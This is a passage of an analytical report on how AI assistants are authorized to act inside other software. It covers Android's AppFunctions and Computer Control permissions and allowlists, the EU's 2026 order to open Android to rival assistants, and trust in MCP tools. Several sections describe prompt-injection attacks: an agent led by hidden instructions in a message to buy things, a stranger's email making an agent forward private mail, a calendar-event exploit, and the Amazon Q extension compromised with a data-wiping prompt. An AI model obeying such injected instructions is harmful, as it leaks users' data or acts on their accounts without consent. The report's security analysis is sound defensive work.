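The Android Developers Blog described an early example in February 2026. The owner of a Samsung Galaxy S26 can ask Gemini, Google's assistant, for pictures of a cat from Samsung's Gallery app. Gemini calls the right function in Gallery and shows the photos itself, so the user never opens Gallery.

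### Who may hold the permission

Google has changed its mind several times about which apps should have EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS. Android 14 already had a similar permission for acting inside other apps. According to Android Developers' *Manifest.permission*, only the user's selected assistant can hold that permission.

In *Add AppFunctions related permissions*, Fahrezi reserved the first version of the new permission for preinstalled apps with the assistant role. An app that published functions could refuse calls from these assistants, but not from a second group of callers, system apps whose role requires them to meet Android's privacy rules for captured content. This version was hidden from outside developers, so it predates the first beta of Android 16, which made the permission public in January 2025 (Android Developers, *Class android.Manifest.permission*, 2025).

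Adesina, in *Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTION permission*, then dropped the role and made the permission available to privileged apps. This took a decision away from the user, because a privileged app could now keep the permission whichever assistant the user chose. Previously, choosing a different assistant had removed the permission from the old one.

The third version makes the permission easier to get but adds other checks. *Merge "Update the protection level of EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission" into main* (Liao) lowered it to "normal", the level Android grants to any app that asks. An app that holds the permission must now also be on a device allowlist, and the user can approve or disapprove its calls. In June 2025, *Update AppSearch visibility for EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission* (MingWei, 2025) applied the same requirement to the index, so an app that is not an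 approved agent cannot look up which functions other apps offer.

Liao's change includes both the old rule and the new, open one, and a software switch decides which applies. Google's public documentation does not describe the new rule. In August 2026 the official reference still limited the permission to privileged apps and apps whose certificates are listed in the system's configuration. In November, Google was telling developers that Android grants it "only to authorized system assistants". The new rule may be in use on some phones, or Google may still be preparing it.

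Most of the older privileged permissions are also available to any app signed with the platform key, but the documented rule covers only privileged apps and apps signed with listed certificates. A thief with a stolen platform key should therefore not be able to sign a new agent and have it call functions in every app on the phone. The certificate list uses the knownSigner flag, so a phone maker can approve an outside company's assistant without preinstalling it, but the system does not check the app's name.

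### The list of approved agents

The allowlist in the newer code is stricter, because each entry pairs an app's package name with a digest of its certificate. An entry for an invented assistant might look like this:

```
com.example.assistant:abcdef0123456789
```

Myren's change *Enforce agent allowlist in AppFunctionAccessService* made the system check callers against this list. It also added commands that let a developer approve more agents from a computer connected to the phone, or turn the list off.

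In August 2025, *Add machine_learning/allowlisted_app_functions_agents to WritableFlags* (Liao, 2025) made the list of approved agents a setting that a server can change after the phone has been sold. The privileged permission allowlist changes only with a system update. If an approved agent turned out to be malicious, whoever controls the server could remove it from phones within days or hours. Samsung, by contrast, was still using its platform key years after it leaked. But the server can also add an agent just as quickly, without the phone's owner or maker doing anything.

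A phone also needs a list when the server sends nothing or sends something it can't read. vaibsinghal, in *Add preloaded fallback for App Functions agent allowlist*, set the order:

1. The phone uses the list from the server if it is valid.
2. If there is no valid list from the server, the phone uses the last valid one it stored.
3. If it has never stored one, it uses a list built into the system image.

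This keeps assistants working when someone makes a typing error on the server. In Liao's *Merge "Enable agent allowlist" into main*, the phone also treats an empty list from the server as a missing one and goes back to its stored copy, so blanking the list would not shut out every agent in an emergency. The server would have to send a valid list that leaves out the agent in question, and an offline phone would keep trusting that agent until it received the new list.

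The same change removed the off switch, which Google's engineers had marked as temporary until the list was ready. It kept the code for adding agents from a computer. If phones on sale use this version, a technically skilled owner could approve an agent that neither Google nor the phone maker chose.

As with any certificate check, the phone would also accept a forged update from a thief who had the approved assistant's signing key.

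### What the user and the target app can refuse

For AppFunctions, the user's consent depends on a property in the manifest of the app that the agent uses. Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager* says an app uses this property to declare that it supports "runtime user control". If the app declares this, Android does not automatically give agents access when the user installs the app. If the developer sets the property to false or omits it, agents have "always allow" access from the start. The user can restrict or block this access in the settings, but has to know that the setting exists.

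Google gives compatibility as the reason, and the property will stop having any effect in a future Android release. It first appears in a revision of the Android 17 interfaces from August 2026, according to Android Developers' *Class android.app.appfunctions.AppFunctionManager* (2026), so few apps can have adopted it yet. For now, an approved agent can call functions in most participating apps without anyone having asked the user. A user who names the app in a request, such as by asking for a new note in a notes app, has arguably consented to the agent using it. The case for consent is weaker when the agent chooses the apps itself, or when it reads an email from someone else while carrying out the request.

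The target app's developer has also lost some control. The first two versions of the permission let apps refuse ordinary agents, but the third version and the current reference no longer mention this option. Until Android 17, an app received the calling agent's name and signature. From Android 17, according to Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions*, the name is always blank and the signature always unknown. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike so that functions behave predictably.

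Hiding the caller's identity stops an app from favouring one company's assistant over another's. It also means that a bank's app cannot accept calls only from agents the bank has examined, so the bank has to rely on the system's choice of agents. The bank can still switch off individual functions or publish none. On phones that an employer manages, a separate permission lets a management app set policy for AppFunctions.

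Google also decides which apps Gemini can use. In October 2026 it opened a preview of its Connected Apps Platform, where developers can sign up to connect their apps to Gemini and Google Search (Diaz, 2026, *'Connected Apps Platform' preview for devs, but users are getting more, too*). A developer who wants Gemini to call an app's functions has to join the preview and submit the app to Google, even if the app follows every technical rule for AppFunctions. Until the platform publishes the app, only testers named by the developer can use it with Gemini, and only in the exact version submitted.

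### Operating an app through its screen

Computer Control is meant to work even with apps that publish no functions, which is most of them. Google's earlier demonstration of a phone agent, Project Astra, recorded the screen and sent taps through interfaces meant for other purposes. The user couldn't use the phone while the agent worked, and an incoming call could interrupt the agent. Android Authority's *Android’s new Computer Control feature shows the Rabbit R1 was ahead* (2025) found that Computer Control instead runs the app on a separate virtual display. A second display mirrors the virtual one, so the user can watch or step in without disturbing the agent.

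Ramin, in *Add ComputerControl access to VirtualDeviceManager*, reserved the first version for apps with certificates on a list. By May 2025 the permission had its present name, ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL, which appears in Pal (2025), in *Allow VDM mirror display creation with ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission*. Google now describes it as a privileged permission for assistants that the device maker has preloaded. According to Android Developers' *Android Computer Control*, a task runs as follows:

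1. The assistant, which must hold the permission, requests a session and names up to six target apps, which it will use one after another. The phone allows only one session at a time.
2. Android shows a dialog that asks the user to let the assistant operate those apps.
3. If the user agrees, Android opens the apps on the virtual display. The assistant takes screenshots, works out what to do, and sends taps, swipes and text.
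4. The assistant hands control to the user when a step needs a person, such as confirming a payment. The user can also take over at any point.

In Android 17's source code, the Android Open Source Project puts the consent dialog for Computer Control in a system package separate from the assistant. That package has its own permission to manage consent. The assistant can request access, but the package asks the user, which is a sensible precaution because the assistant can press buttons.

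Once the user agrees, most of what the agent can do comes from the target app. The user is already signed in to the food delivery app, which has a saved address and perhaps a saved card. The agent needs no permission to use these, because the delivery app does the work under its own user ID. The sandbox still separates the two apps' files, but that matters less when one app can see the other's screen and press its buttons. A privileged permission normally covers one function, such as installing apps, but here a single permission can let the agent do anything the user could do in the target app, except what the assistant's own rules forbid.

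The target app's developer has no part in this decision. Google tells developers that they don't need to change anything for an assistant to operate their app, and its guide describes no way to decline. Gemini's screen automation (Google's name for the feature in its settings) does not work on apps that are available as Connected Apps, so a developer who doesn't want an agent tapping through the app can avoid it indirectly by offering Google a connection.

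### Gemini's settings and its list of apps

Gemini was the first assistant to use the system publicly. When the setting appeared in a beta of Android 16, it listed only the Google app, which runs Gemini, according to 9to5Google's *Android 16 QPR3 adds ‘Screen automation’ on Pixel 10 for ‘computer use’*. The user could choose "Always allow", "Ask every time" (the default) or "Don't allow".

The released version offers the same three choices. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* lists further protections. Gemini may pause and ask the user to take over to enter passwords or payment details, sign in or complete a purchase. It "aims to" ask for confirmation before sending a message or changing a delivery address. The user can watch the virtual display and stop the task at any time.

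Gemini provides these protections, not Android. Android prompts the user for permission to let the assistant operate the apps, but the documented flow has no separate system dialog for the purchase. Another preloaded assistant could have different protections. Google also warns that Gemini might buy something without permission, by mistake or because it followed instructions hidden in an app or message. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does. That is a lot to expect of users, since the feature is meant to let them do something else while the agent works in the background.

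Gemini can operate only certain apps. It started in March 2026 with six, including Uber, DoorDash and Starbucks, and Google announced support for more than 40 in July. In November, Siddiqui found the list that Google's servers send to phones with Android 17 (*Google's hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation*, 2026). It had 106 apps on November 10 and 114 two days later. A test version of Android had 20 more.

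Each entry pairs a package name with a signing certificate, so Gemini will operate only the genuine version of an app. The certificate check applies to the app receiving the taps as well as to the agent, which protects users from a counterfeit delivery app that waits for an agent to enter an order. Being on the list doesn't mean that an app is suitable for automation or that the feature works with it. Microsoft Word and Outlook are listed, for example, but Gemini can't yet operate them directly.

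The list also has commercial effects. Google had just announced the feature's expansion to India, where Gemini could order from Zomato and Blinkit but not from their rivals Swiggy and Zepto. When Siddiqui asked Gemini to order a meal on Zomato, it got past a screen about dark mode, found the restaurant and dish, added the right portion to the cart and left the payment to him. Swiggy customers could not authorize Gemini to do the same in that app, because Google had not listed it.

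Google may loosen the supervision further. The virtual display could already stay active after the phone locked, but the user had to unlock the phone to start a session. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reports that text in a system app describes a feature that would let trusted apps complete tasks "even if the screen is locked", once the user has paired them with a PIN. Google has not announced the feature and may never release it.

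### Whether consent changes the older bargain

Google makes the operating system, the phone and the agent on a Pixel. Samsung preloads another company's agent on the Galaxy S26, and so vouches for it to everyone who buys the phone. In both cases, a company vouches for an agent that will use someone else's accounts. The table compares this arrangement with an ordinary privileged permission.

| Type of access | Who vouches for the app or agent | Who consents | Who can withdraw access |
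|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary privileged permission | Device maker, through its allowlist | Nobody is asked | Device maker, through a system update |
| AppFunctions, as documented | Device maker, or whoever lists the agent's certificate | Target's developer, by publishing functions; the user, if the target supports user control | The user, in settings; the target's developer, by disabling functions |
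| AppFunctions with the agent allowlist | Whoever controls the list on the server | As above | As above, and whoever controls the list |
| Computer Control | Device maker, by preloading the assistant | The user, in a system dialog | The user, in settings or by stopping a task |

Computer Control with "Ask every time" differs in substance from the older permissions, which were granted silently. Google's best reason for not asking users about privileged permissions was that refusing them could break the phone. Someone who refuses to let Gemini operate a delivery app can still place the order themselves. People can also understand the request, and they can change their answer without waiting for a system update. These rules would have made it much harder for a preinstalled app to collect data in secret.

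"Always allow" weakens this considerably. The user answers once, before knowing which tasks or apps will come up, and the agent then has standing access much like that of a privileged app. The user can still turn it off, which owners of phones with Adups or LovelyFont could not easily do. But the original answer is weak evidence that the user would have agreed to a particular message or order months later.

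AppFunctions has changed less. If an app has not adopted user control, the agent gets access because of where the agent came from, and the system doesn't ask the user. This is the older arrangement, except that the access can now be turned off. The risk is smaller than with full control of the screen, because the functions are narrower and their developers chose to publish them. But the default treats a function that searches someone's email the same as one that plays a song, even though there is at least as much reason to ask the user about the email search.

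Consent also doesn't let users choose which assistants are eligible, only refuse the ones the companies have chosen. A person may trust a small company's assistant more than the one that came with the phone, but under the documented rules their approval cannot give the small company's assistant either permission. This is why rival assistant makers have sought access through regulators.

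## The European order to open Android to rival assistants, 2026

Android users can download almost any company's AI assistant but cannot give it the system permissions that let Gemini act inside other apps. In July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to change this in the EU. Google says the order puts users at risk. The two sides disagree about whether the company behind an operating system may reserve the strongest permissions for its own agent and those that phone makers have chosen, and about who should examine the other agents.

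### The law and its exception

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law from 2022, sets rules for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper with an operating system to give other companies free and effective access to the same hardware and software features its own services can use. If Gemini can order a meal through a delivery app, Google must make it possible for a rival assistant to do the same.

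As an exception, the article lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to stop this access from compromising the integrity of the operating system or its features, if it can justify them. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary on the Android decision, stresses the word "integrity", which is narrower than security or privacy. For example, an assistant that copied its user's messages to an advertiser would harm the user, but the operating system would still work as designed.

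On January 27, 2026, the European Commission opened specification proceedings, which set out in detail what a gatekeeper must do to comply. It had six months to finish them, according to its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* (2026). It published draft measures on April 27, took comments until May 13 and adopted its decision on July 16. According to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the decision is binding, but the proceedings do not assess whether Google has broken the law and cannot lead to a fine.

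Google has appealed the order to the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, Sood (2026) reported on September 29 in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*. The appeal also covers a separate order to share search data. Google argues that the orders would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Under EU law, an appeal suspends a decision only if the court orders it, so Google has to keep preparing to comply.

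### The case for opening Android

About 60% of mobile users in Europe have Android phones. The economist Fiona Scott Morton argues that most people carry only one phone, so an assistant that works badly on it has no other good way to reach them. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, written before the final decision, Scott Morton (2026) compares this with web search, where Google paid phone makers, browsers, mobile operators and Apple to make its search engine the default, which cut rivals off from the queries they needed to improve. Authorities in Europe and the United States then spent more than a decade trying to undo the damage, with little success. She would rather prevent a monopoly in assistants than try to break one up later.

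This argument depends on a forecast, and Scott Morton accepts that competition among AI companies is arguably stronger now than it was in the early days of search. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity have tens of millions of daily users on Android without any special access. But their popularity shows only that people like them for what an ordinary app can do. It is little evidence of whether they could compete with Gemini at booking a taxi, because Android does not let them do that.

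In its statement on the decision, *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google says that Android is already open to other assistants. It says that they use Android's capabilities safely and that phone makers play "a key role in vetting them". The Commission says that the main features are almost exclusively available to Gemini. Both descriptions fit the documented rule for Computer Control. The rule admits any assistant that a phone maker has preloaded, so a company without a preloading deal is shut out regardless of its assistant's qualities.

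### What Google has to open

The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* (2026) describes. Google may limit five of them to certified services.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Wake words | Listen for its own phrase, even with the display off | No |
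| Centralised app data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions without being asked, based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Call functions in other apps, for example through AppFunctions | Yes |
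| Screen automation | Operate other apps through their screens, as Gemini does with Computer Control | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models that come with Android, on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone and share them with other apps | No |
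| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Google must provide all this free of charge, on other makers' Android phones as well as its own. When it adds a function to one of these features for its own services, it must give rivals the function at the same time. Users must be able to consent to each feature for each assistant, but Google may not add unnecessary steps. It also may not reserve a feature for the phone's default assistant. This last rule changes how Android works. Scott Morton points out that access to the phone's central index of app data currently depends on the assistant role, which only one app can hold.

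The order also covers Google's own apps, so rival assistants will be able to carry out tasks in Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Other developers can decide whether to offer their apps' data and functions to assistants, but they may not be able to choose between assistants. *European Commission* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, interprets the decision to mean that if Slack shares its content with Gemini, it must share it with every assistant. The Commission's summary leaves this unclear. AppFunctions in Android 17 already works much as the post describes, since the target app no longer receives the identity of the agent calling it.

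Most of the features are due in Android 18, and by August 1, 2027, at the latest. Google must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time in Android 19, and by August 1, 2028, at the latest. The draft had set most of its deadlines for January 2027.

### How certification would work

The Commission allows certification for the five restricted features because some of them are sensitive. Google may set objective, non-discriminatory conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but not commercial ones. It must publish draft terms for comment by February 1, 2027, and final terms by May 1, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks, so a company that applies on the first day should have an answer about two months before the features are due.

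Some of the conditions will be hard to measure. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" and have advanced reasoning capabilities that let it act on the user's intent. Its developer may have to show that it keeps up with new AI vulnerabilities. A tester can check whether an app holds a particular permission, but whether an assistant is "adequately" hardened is a matter of judgement, and Google will write the detailed terms.

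Google and independent bodies called trusted certification authorities will both be able to certify assistants. In *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, complain that an app could gain access through these bodies "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". According to the legal commentary, Google has much more control, since it approves the authorities, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. The two accounts are compatible if Google chooses the authorities but does not review each of their decisions.

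Google can also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause users severe and immediate harm. The commentary objects that nobody has defined how strong this evidence must be, and that Google's automated tools for disabling apps have a record of false alarms. A wrongly suspended assistant could lose customers to Gemini within days. But waiting for a regulator to decide could be worse, since an assistant that can read messages and operate a shopping app could do a lot of damage in the meantime. The leak of platform keys in 2022 showed the risk of having no quick way to withdraw trust.

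### Distrust of third parties

In March 2025 the Commission had taken a harder line with Apple, in a decision about how other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones, work with iPhones. According to the Wolters Kluwer commentary, the Commission held that a gatekeeper cannot justify restrictions "by the mere fact that third parties are not the gatekeeper". It reasoned that trust is a subjective judgement that only the gatekeeper controls and nobody else can verify, and that gatekeepers should not decide which companies can benefit from the law. It also found that the EU's legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access and rejected them in favour of integrity alone.

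The commentator calls the Android decision a blatant contradiction of this. Certification lets Google assess its competitors individually, partly on their reputation, before they can use the features that matter most to a rival assistant. In the commentator's view, this gives Google back the discretion the Commission had taken away.

The contradiction is less complete than this suggests. Refusing an assistant because it failed a published test is different from refusing it because of who made it, and the Apple decision objected to judgements that outsiders cannot check. Independent certifiers and an appeals process make Google's judgements easier to check, although Google's role in choosing both weakens that protection. The features most valuable to a competitor are also the most dangerous if misused, so restricting them does not show that the Commission gave in to Google. The commentator's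 preferred explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones.

The final decision gives outsiders less information for checking Google's compliance than the draft would have. The draft would have required Google to submit public versions of all its progress reports. Google must now do so automatically only for the final report on each feature, and for other reports only if the Commission asks. The decision also replaces several requirements for specific programming interfaces with a requirement for equivalent results. A rival can test a documented interface itself and complain if it does not work. Proving that an assistant gets worse results than Gemini takes much more effort, and according to the commentary, the Commission probably lacks the staff for it.

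### The security objections

Kleidermacher and Liderman argue that the companies responsible for a phone have reasons to protect its user that other companies lack. They welcome certification but think it has two large gaps. First, ambient data is not on the restricted list, so an unvetted app could get continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen. Second, users must be able to bypass certification and give any app even screen automation, and a scammer who can persuade someone to read out a password could also persuade them to do this.

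According to the Commission's summary, rival assistants' access to ambient data is subject to the same user consent and awareness conditions that apply to Google. These conditions make secret recording less likely but do not protect a user who is tricked into agreeing. Android already lets ordinary apps record the screen with the user's consent, so the new risk comes mainly from access that lasts longer and continues in the background.

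The summary does not mention a bypass. If the decision requires one, Google could copy the 24-hour wait it imposes on people who install unregistered apps, but it would have to persuade the Commission that this friction is necessary. Scott Morton warns that platforms have used burdensome permissions and warnings to defeat users' choices before, and outsiders may not be able to tell a warning meant to stop scammers from one meant to protect Gemini.

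Twelve outside experts signed Google's post. Several work for companies, including DEKRA, SGS and TrustCB, that test or certify products and could gain business from strict certification. That does not make the experts wrong, but the post's evidence is weaker than its tone suggests. Most of its figures show that phone scams are common and that criminals use AI, but not how much harm a rival assistant with system access would add.

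David Rogers, one of the signatories, had made a more specific case in May. Rogers runs the security company Copper Horse and used to chair the mobile industry's fraud and security group. In a response to the Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for Alphabet to ensure interoperability with Android*, Rogers (2026) describes how companies that sell spyware get access to phones. They set up front companies, falsify documents and look for small suppliers who already have the access they want. They also misuse accessibility features, which let software for disabled people read the screen and press buttons, much as an AI agent does. Rogers found the word "security" only once in the two documents describing the draft, in a passage about updates.

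Rogers was writing about the draft, before the Commission added certification. A certifier might catch a crude front company, though perhaps not one with good paperwork and a working assistant. The same tactics also work against the system Google wants to keep, because a spyware company can approach a phone maker's supplier too. The record of preinstalled software gives little reason to assume phone makers vet their partners well.

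Apple (2026), responding to the same consultation, argued that the draft left users to protect themselves by answering permission requests, and that people cannot realistically keep track of lasting permissions that interact across several apps. For example, someone might reasonably let an assistant read their email, and separately let it send messages, without realising that a stranger's email could now cause it to send one. Google's engineers gave a similar reason for keeping users out of decisions about privileged permissions. Apple has an interest in the outcome, since the Commission could make similar demands about the iPhone, but the Commission later added certification, which suggests that it also did not think consent was always enough.

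### From origin to examination

At present, an assistant qualifies for these powers if a phone maker preloaded it or, for AppFunctions, if its certificate is on an approved list. Under the European decision, a downloaded assistant could qualify by passing tests. Its signature would then serve only to show that the app on the phone is the one that passed. Google's existing list of approved agents could be used for this with few changes, but Google has not said it will do so.

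Testing has an advantage over provenance, because someone has to look at how the agent behaves. But test results can become outdated, and this is a bigger problem for assistants than for an allowlist of ordinary apps. A signature covers the app's file, but the language model that chooses the actions often runs on the company's servers. The company can replace the model there without updating the app, so an assistant could pass in May and behave differently in June. This helps explain the conditions about a developer's policies and processes, which the legal commentary finds so hard to verify. They are a way to judge whether the company will keep the assistant safe after the test, but they also make trust depend once again on who made the assistant.

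Google's own agent, Gemini, also keeps an advantage. The Commission's summary describes the conditions as a limit on third parties and does not mention a test for Gemini. Google warns that Gemini might follow instructions hidden in an app or message, so Gemini would probably fail if the terms required an assistant to resist every such attack. A fair standard would require rivals to resist these attacks about as well as Gemini does, and someone would have to test Gemini to set it.

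Under another proposal, Google would no longer set the criteria for deep system access. In April, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from a network of free-market think tanks, suggested giving that access only to products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. But Kleidermacher and Liderman note that a European security standard for AI from December 2025 does not yet cover threats specific to agents, so an outside body may have no suitable test to apply.

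Apple would put a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would ask this agent to do a task, such as sending an email, and the agent would check the request against what the user wanted before carrying it out. The rival would not get direct access to the user's data. This arrangement would limit what a malicious or confused assistant could do. It would also let the platform owner's software decide which competitors' requests to carry out, and competitors would have to trust it to treat them fairly.

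Daring Fireball raises the possibility that Google could also comply by removing Gemini's special access, but doubts that the decision allows it. Gemini would become an ordinary app, as Google Play already is on GrapheneOS, and no company's agent would have special access. Unlike much of Google Play, an agent that operates other apps cannot do its main job inside the sandbox, so European users would lose the feature. Daring Fireball thinks it more likely that Google will build everything the Commission wants and that no major assistant will use it, because the work would be useful only on Android in the EU. Similarly, Apple built a way for other companies to bring their own browser engines to iPhones in the EU, and by July 2026 none had done so.

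## Trusting agent tools by their publisher, 2024 to 2026

On Android, Google and the phone makers decide which assistants may act inside other apps. On a computer, the user or an employer usually decides, and can connect an agent to tools from almost anyone. Many of these connections use MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024. A company or hobbyist writes an MCP server, a program that offers an agent tools for tasks such as searching a mailbox or deleting a file. The application that runs the agent, called the host, controls whether the user gets a prompt before a tool call.

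Model Context Protocol (2025) requires hosts to "obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But it also gives them information that helps them decide when to skip asking for consent, and how much they should rely on that information depends on who published the tool.

### Hints from the server

A server can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The standard's maintainers explain them in a blog post, Model Context Protocol (2026).

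| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | What a host might do if true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation |
| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things | True | Show a warning |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside systems | True | Check the results for untrusted content |

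A tool without hints should therefore get the most cautious treatment, although hosts vary in how strictly they follow these defaults.

A malicious server can label a file-deleting tool as read-only. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore tells hosts to treat such labels, called hints, as untrusted "unless they come from trusted servers". During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a host could use a hint it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, wanted hosts to ignore all hints from untrusted servers. Under the final rule, each host decides how much weight to give a hint based on what it knows about the server.

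This uses provenance more carefully than Android's signature rule does, because a trusted publisher only makes the hint believable, and the hint then helps the host decide whether to ask for confirmation. A trusted company's file-deletion tool would still need confirmation.

According to the maintainers, most hosts in practice trust a server once someone has installed it, and they take its hints into account no matter who wrote them.

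### Checking the publisher's name

The official MCP Registry, still in preview in November 2026, lists public servers and checks who may use each name. A developer who logs in with the account "alice" on GitHub, a code-sharing site, can publish servers whose names begin with io.github.alice. To use a name based on example.com, a company must show that it controls that domain by adding a public key to the domain's records or placing a file on its website.

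According to the Model Context Protocol publishing guide, only an owner of a GitHub organization can now publish to the registry under the organization's name. Previously, any member could publish a server under that name or overwrite an existing one.

A company can withdraw a leaked key faster than a phone maker can, by deleting the key from its domain records. If the company adds a new key and forgets to delete the old one, the registry will accept both.

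None of this involves examining the server's code. The Model Context Protocol registry stores each server's name and installation details, while the package itself is usually hosted elsewhere. In its moderation policy, the registry promises to remove malware but tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and leaves most of the checking to other package collections.

### Signing and containment in Windows

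Microsoft has stricter plans for Windows, which has its own registry of agent connectors (Microsoft's name for MCP servers that agents can find there). Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) listed five requirements for a server:

1. The developer must sign the code.
2. The server cannot change the definitions of its tools while it is running.
3. The functions it offers must pass security testing.
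4. It must have a package identity, which tells Windows which app it belongs to.
5. It must declare the privileges it needs.

Microsoft said these requirements could change, and its documentation still describes the registry as a preview. Microsoft gives two reasons for signing: it establishes where the code came from and makes revocation possible. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) applies the second reason to agents, which need a trusted signature so that Windows can block those that behave badly. Using signatures this way doesn't assume that signed software is safe.

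Windows also limits connectors after checking their origin. They run in a separate session under their own account, without direct access to the user's files, saved passwords or open windows. According to Microsoft's containment guide, this also applies to the connectors that come with Windows. One of these, described in Microsoft's overview of the registry, is a File Explorer connector that can read and change files. Connectors in a simpler format called MCP bundles can't run in the separate session, so Microsoft makes them unavailable through the registry unless someone turns on a setting that reduces protection.

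Users also have some control over agents. As of December 2025, the agent features in Windows were off until an administrator turned them on, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Windows then asked permission before agents could run connectors. For each agent, the user could set access to six common folders, such as Documents and Downloads, to "always", "ask every time" or "never".

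### Approvals in two coding agents

Coding agents make many tool calls, so their makers have a strong reason to leave out confirmation prompts. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses MCP's hints to sort tools by risk. According to Vaughan (2026) in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, Codex asks for confirmation when the hints indicate that a tool has external access, and follows the user's configured approval policy for tools rated lower-risk. Vaughan stresses that the hints enforce nothing and that the actual protection comes from Codex's sandbox.

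Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q, shows what can go wrong with a vendor's built-in tools. Amazon made both the agent and the tool, and its cloud company, AWS, had let the agent run some commands without confirmation. According to a security bulletin (AWS, 2025), AWS began requiring confirmation for certain commands on July 17, 2025, and for others, including ping and dig, on July 29. Programmers use ping and dig to check network connections and look up internet addresses, but an attacker could also use them to send out data if a developer accepted a suggestion that came from prompt injection.

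### The case for inherited trust

Suppose a company runs both a mail service and an agent, and gives the agent a tool to search its customers' mail. There is a good case for letting the agent use this tool without asking permission.

The company already stores the mail and runs the agent, so nobody new gains access, as with the notes and reminders apps in the Android example. If the search tool fails, customers know which company is responsible, and that company can fix both the tool and the agent. Leaving out unnecessary prompts should also make people pay more attention to the rest.

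MCP's maintainers accept a version of this argument for organizations. A business that runs its own servers behind a login has good reason to let their hints affect its approval rules, but much less reason to do so for a random server from the internet.

### What a new tool adds

A tool often gives a new party access to the user's data, even when the agent and the tool come from one company. A company that runs a language model online already has the user's conversations, but a file connector can also give it access to documents that have never left the user's computer.

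The mail company already has the data, but its new search tool could still help a stranger get it. The programmer Simon Willison warns of a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The search tool provides the first two, because it returns both private mail and text written by strangers. If the agent can also send mail, a prompt injection in a stranger's message could make it search the mailbox and forward what it finds, even though the same company made every tool and each one works as designed.

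Researchers have demonstrated this kind of attack with a malicious calendar event, an MCP server for calendars and a tool that runs code on the computer. MCP's maintainers point out that the risk of a tool for searching email depends on the other tools in the session. A host could let the agent search mail freely, but ask the user before the agent sends anything once it has read a stranger's message. Knowing who published the tools doesn't help the host decide when to ask.

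Access can spread even further in the Windows preview, where letting a host app read files for one server gives every other server the app uses the same access. Servers in the separate session can also use the internet. A user who lets a document tool read the Documents folder may therefore also let another company's weather tool read it and send the contents elsewhere. Microsoft's 2025 plan had promised separate approval for each pair of app and tool, with finer control over individual resources.

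### Accountability and prompts

A single accountable company can fix a problem quickly, but customers may be harmed before it does. In June 2026 AWS disclosed a flaw in the software behind Amazon Q's plugins. If a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's files could run automatically, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026). The software did come from AWS, but that had not protected users from the flaw.

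Getting the agent and the tool from the same vendor can also remove an independent check. An agent company has little to lose by blocking another company's faulty tool, but blocking its own means admitting a mistake and disabling part of its product.

The argument about prompts is stronger, but it supports skipping prompts for harmless calls to any reliable publisher's tools, not for every call to a first-party tool. Reading a public web page needs no more supervision if another company wrote the tool. Vendors can also reduce prompts by offering less powerful tools. GitHub's MCP server, for example, has a read-only mode that about 17% of its users turn on.

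Some developers of autonomous agents rely on sandboxes because they find confirmations disruptive. Microsoft (2026) also supports using them because an agent's behavior, unlike an ordinary program's, isn't fixed in advance. A sandbox works whether or not the user reads a dialog carefully, so the choice between trusting a vendor and asking the user matters less.

### Amazon Q, July 2025

Inherited trust also assumes that the vendor meant to release the code. On July 13, 2025, someone added malicious code to the public source code of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. The malicious code included a prompt and was meant to wipe data, according to TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked*. The extension had nearly a million installs from Microsoft's official marketplace.

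The attacker got a GitHub access token from the extension's build configuration. Amazon had given the token more permissions than it needed, so the attacker could use it to change the code. Amazon's automated process then included the change in version 1.84.0, as AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains. Users who checked where the extension came from would have correctly found that it was Amazon's official release.

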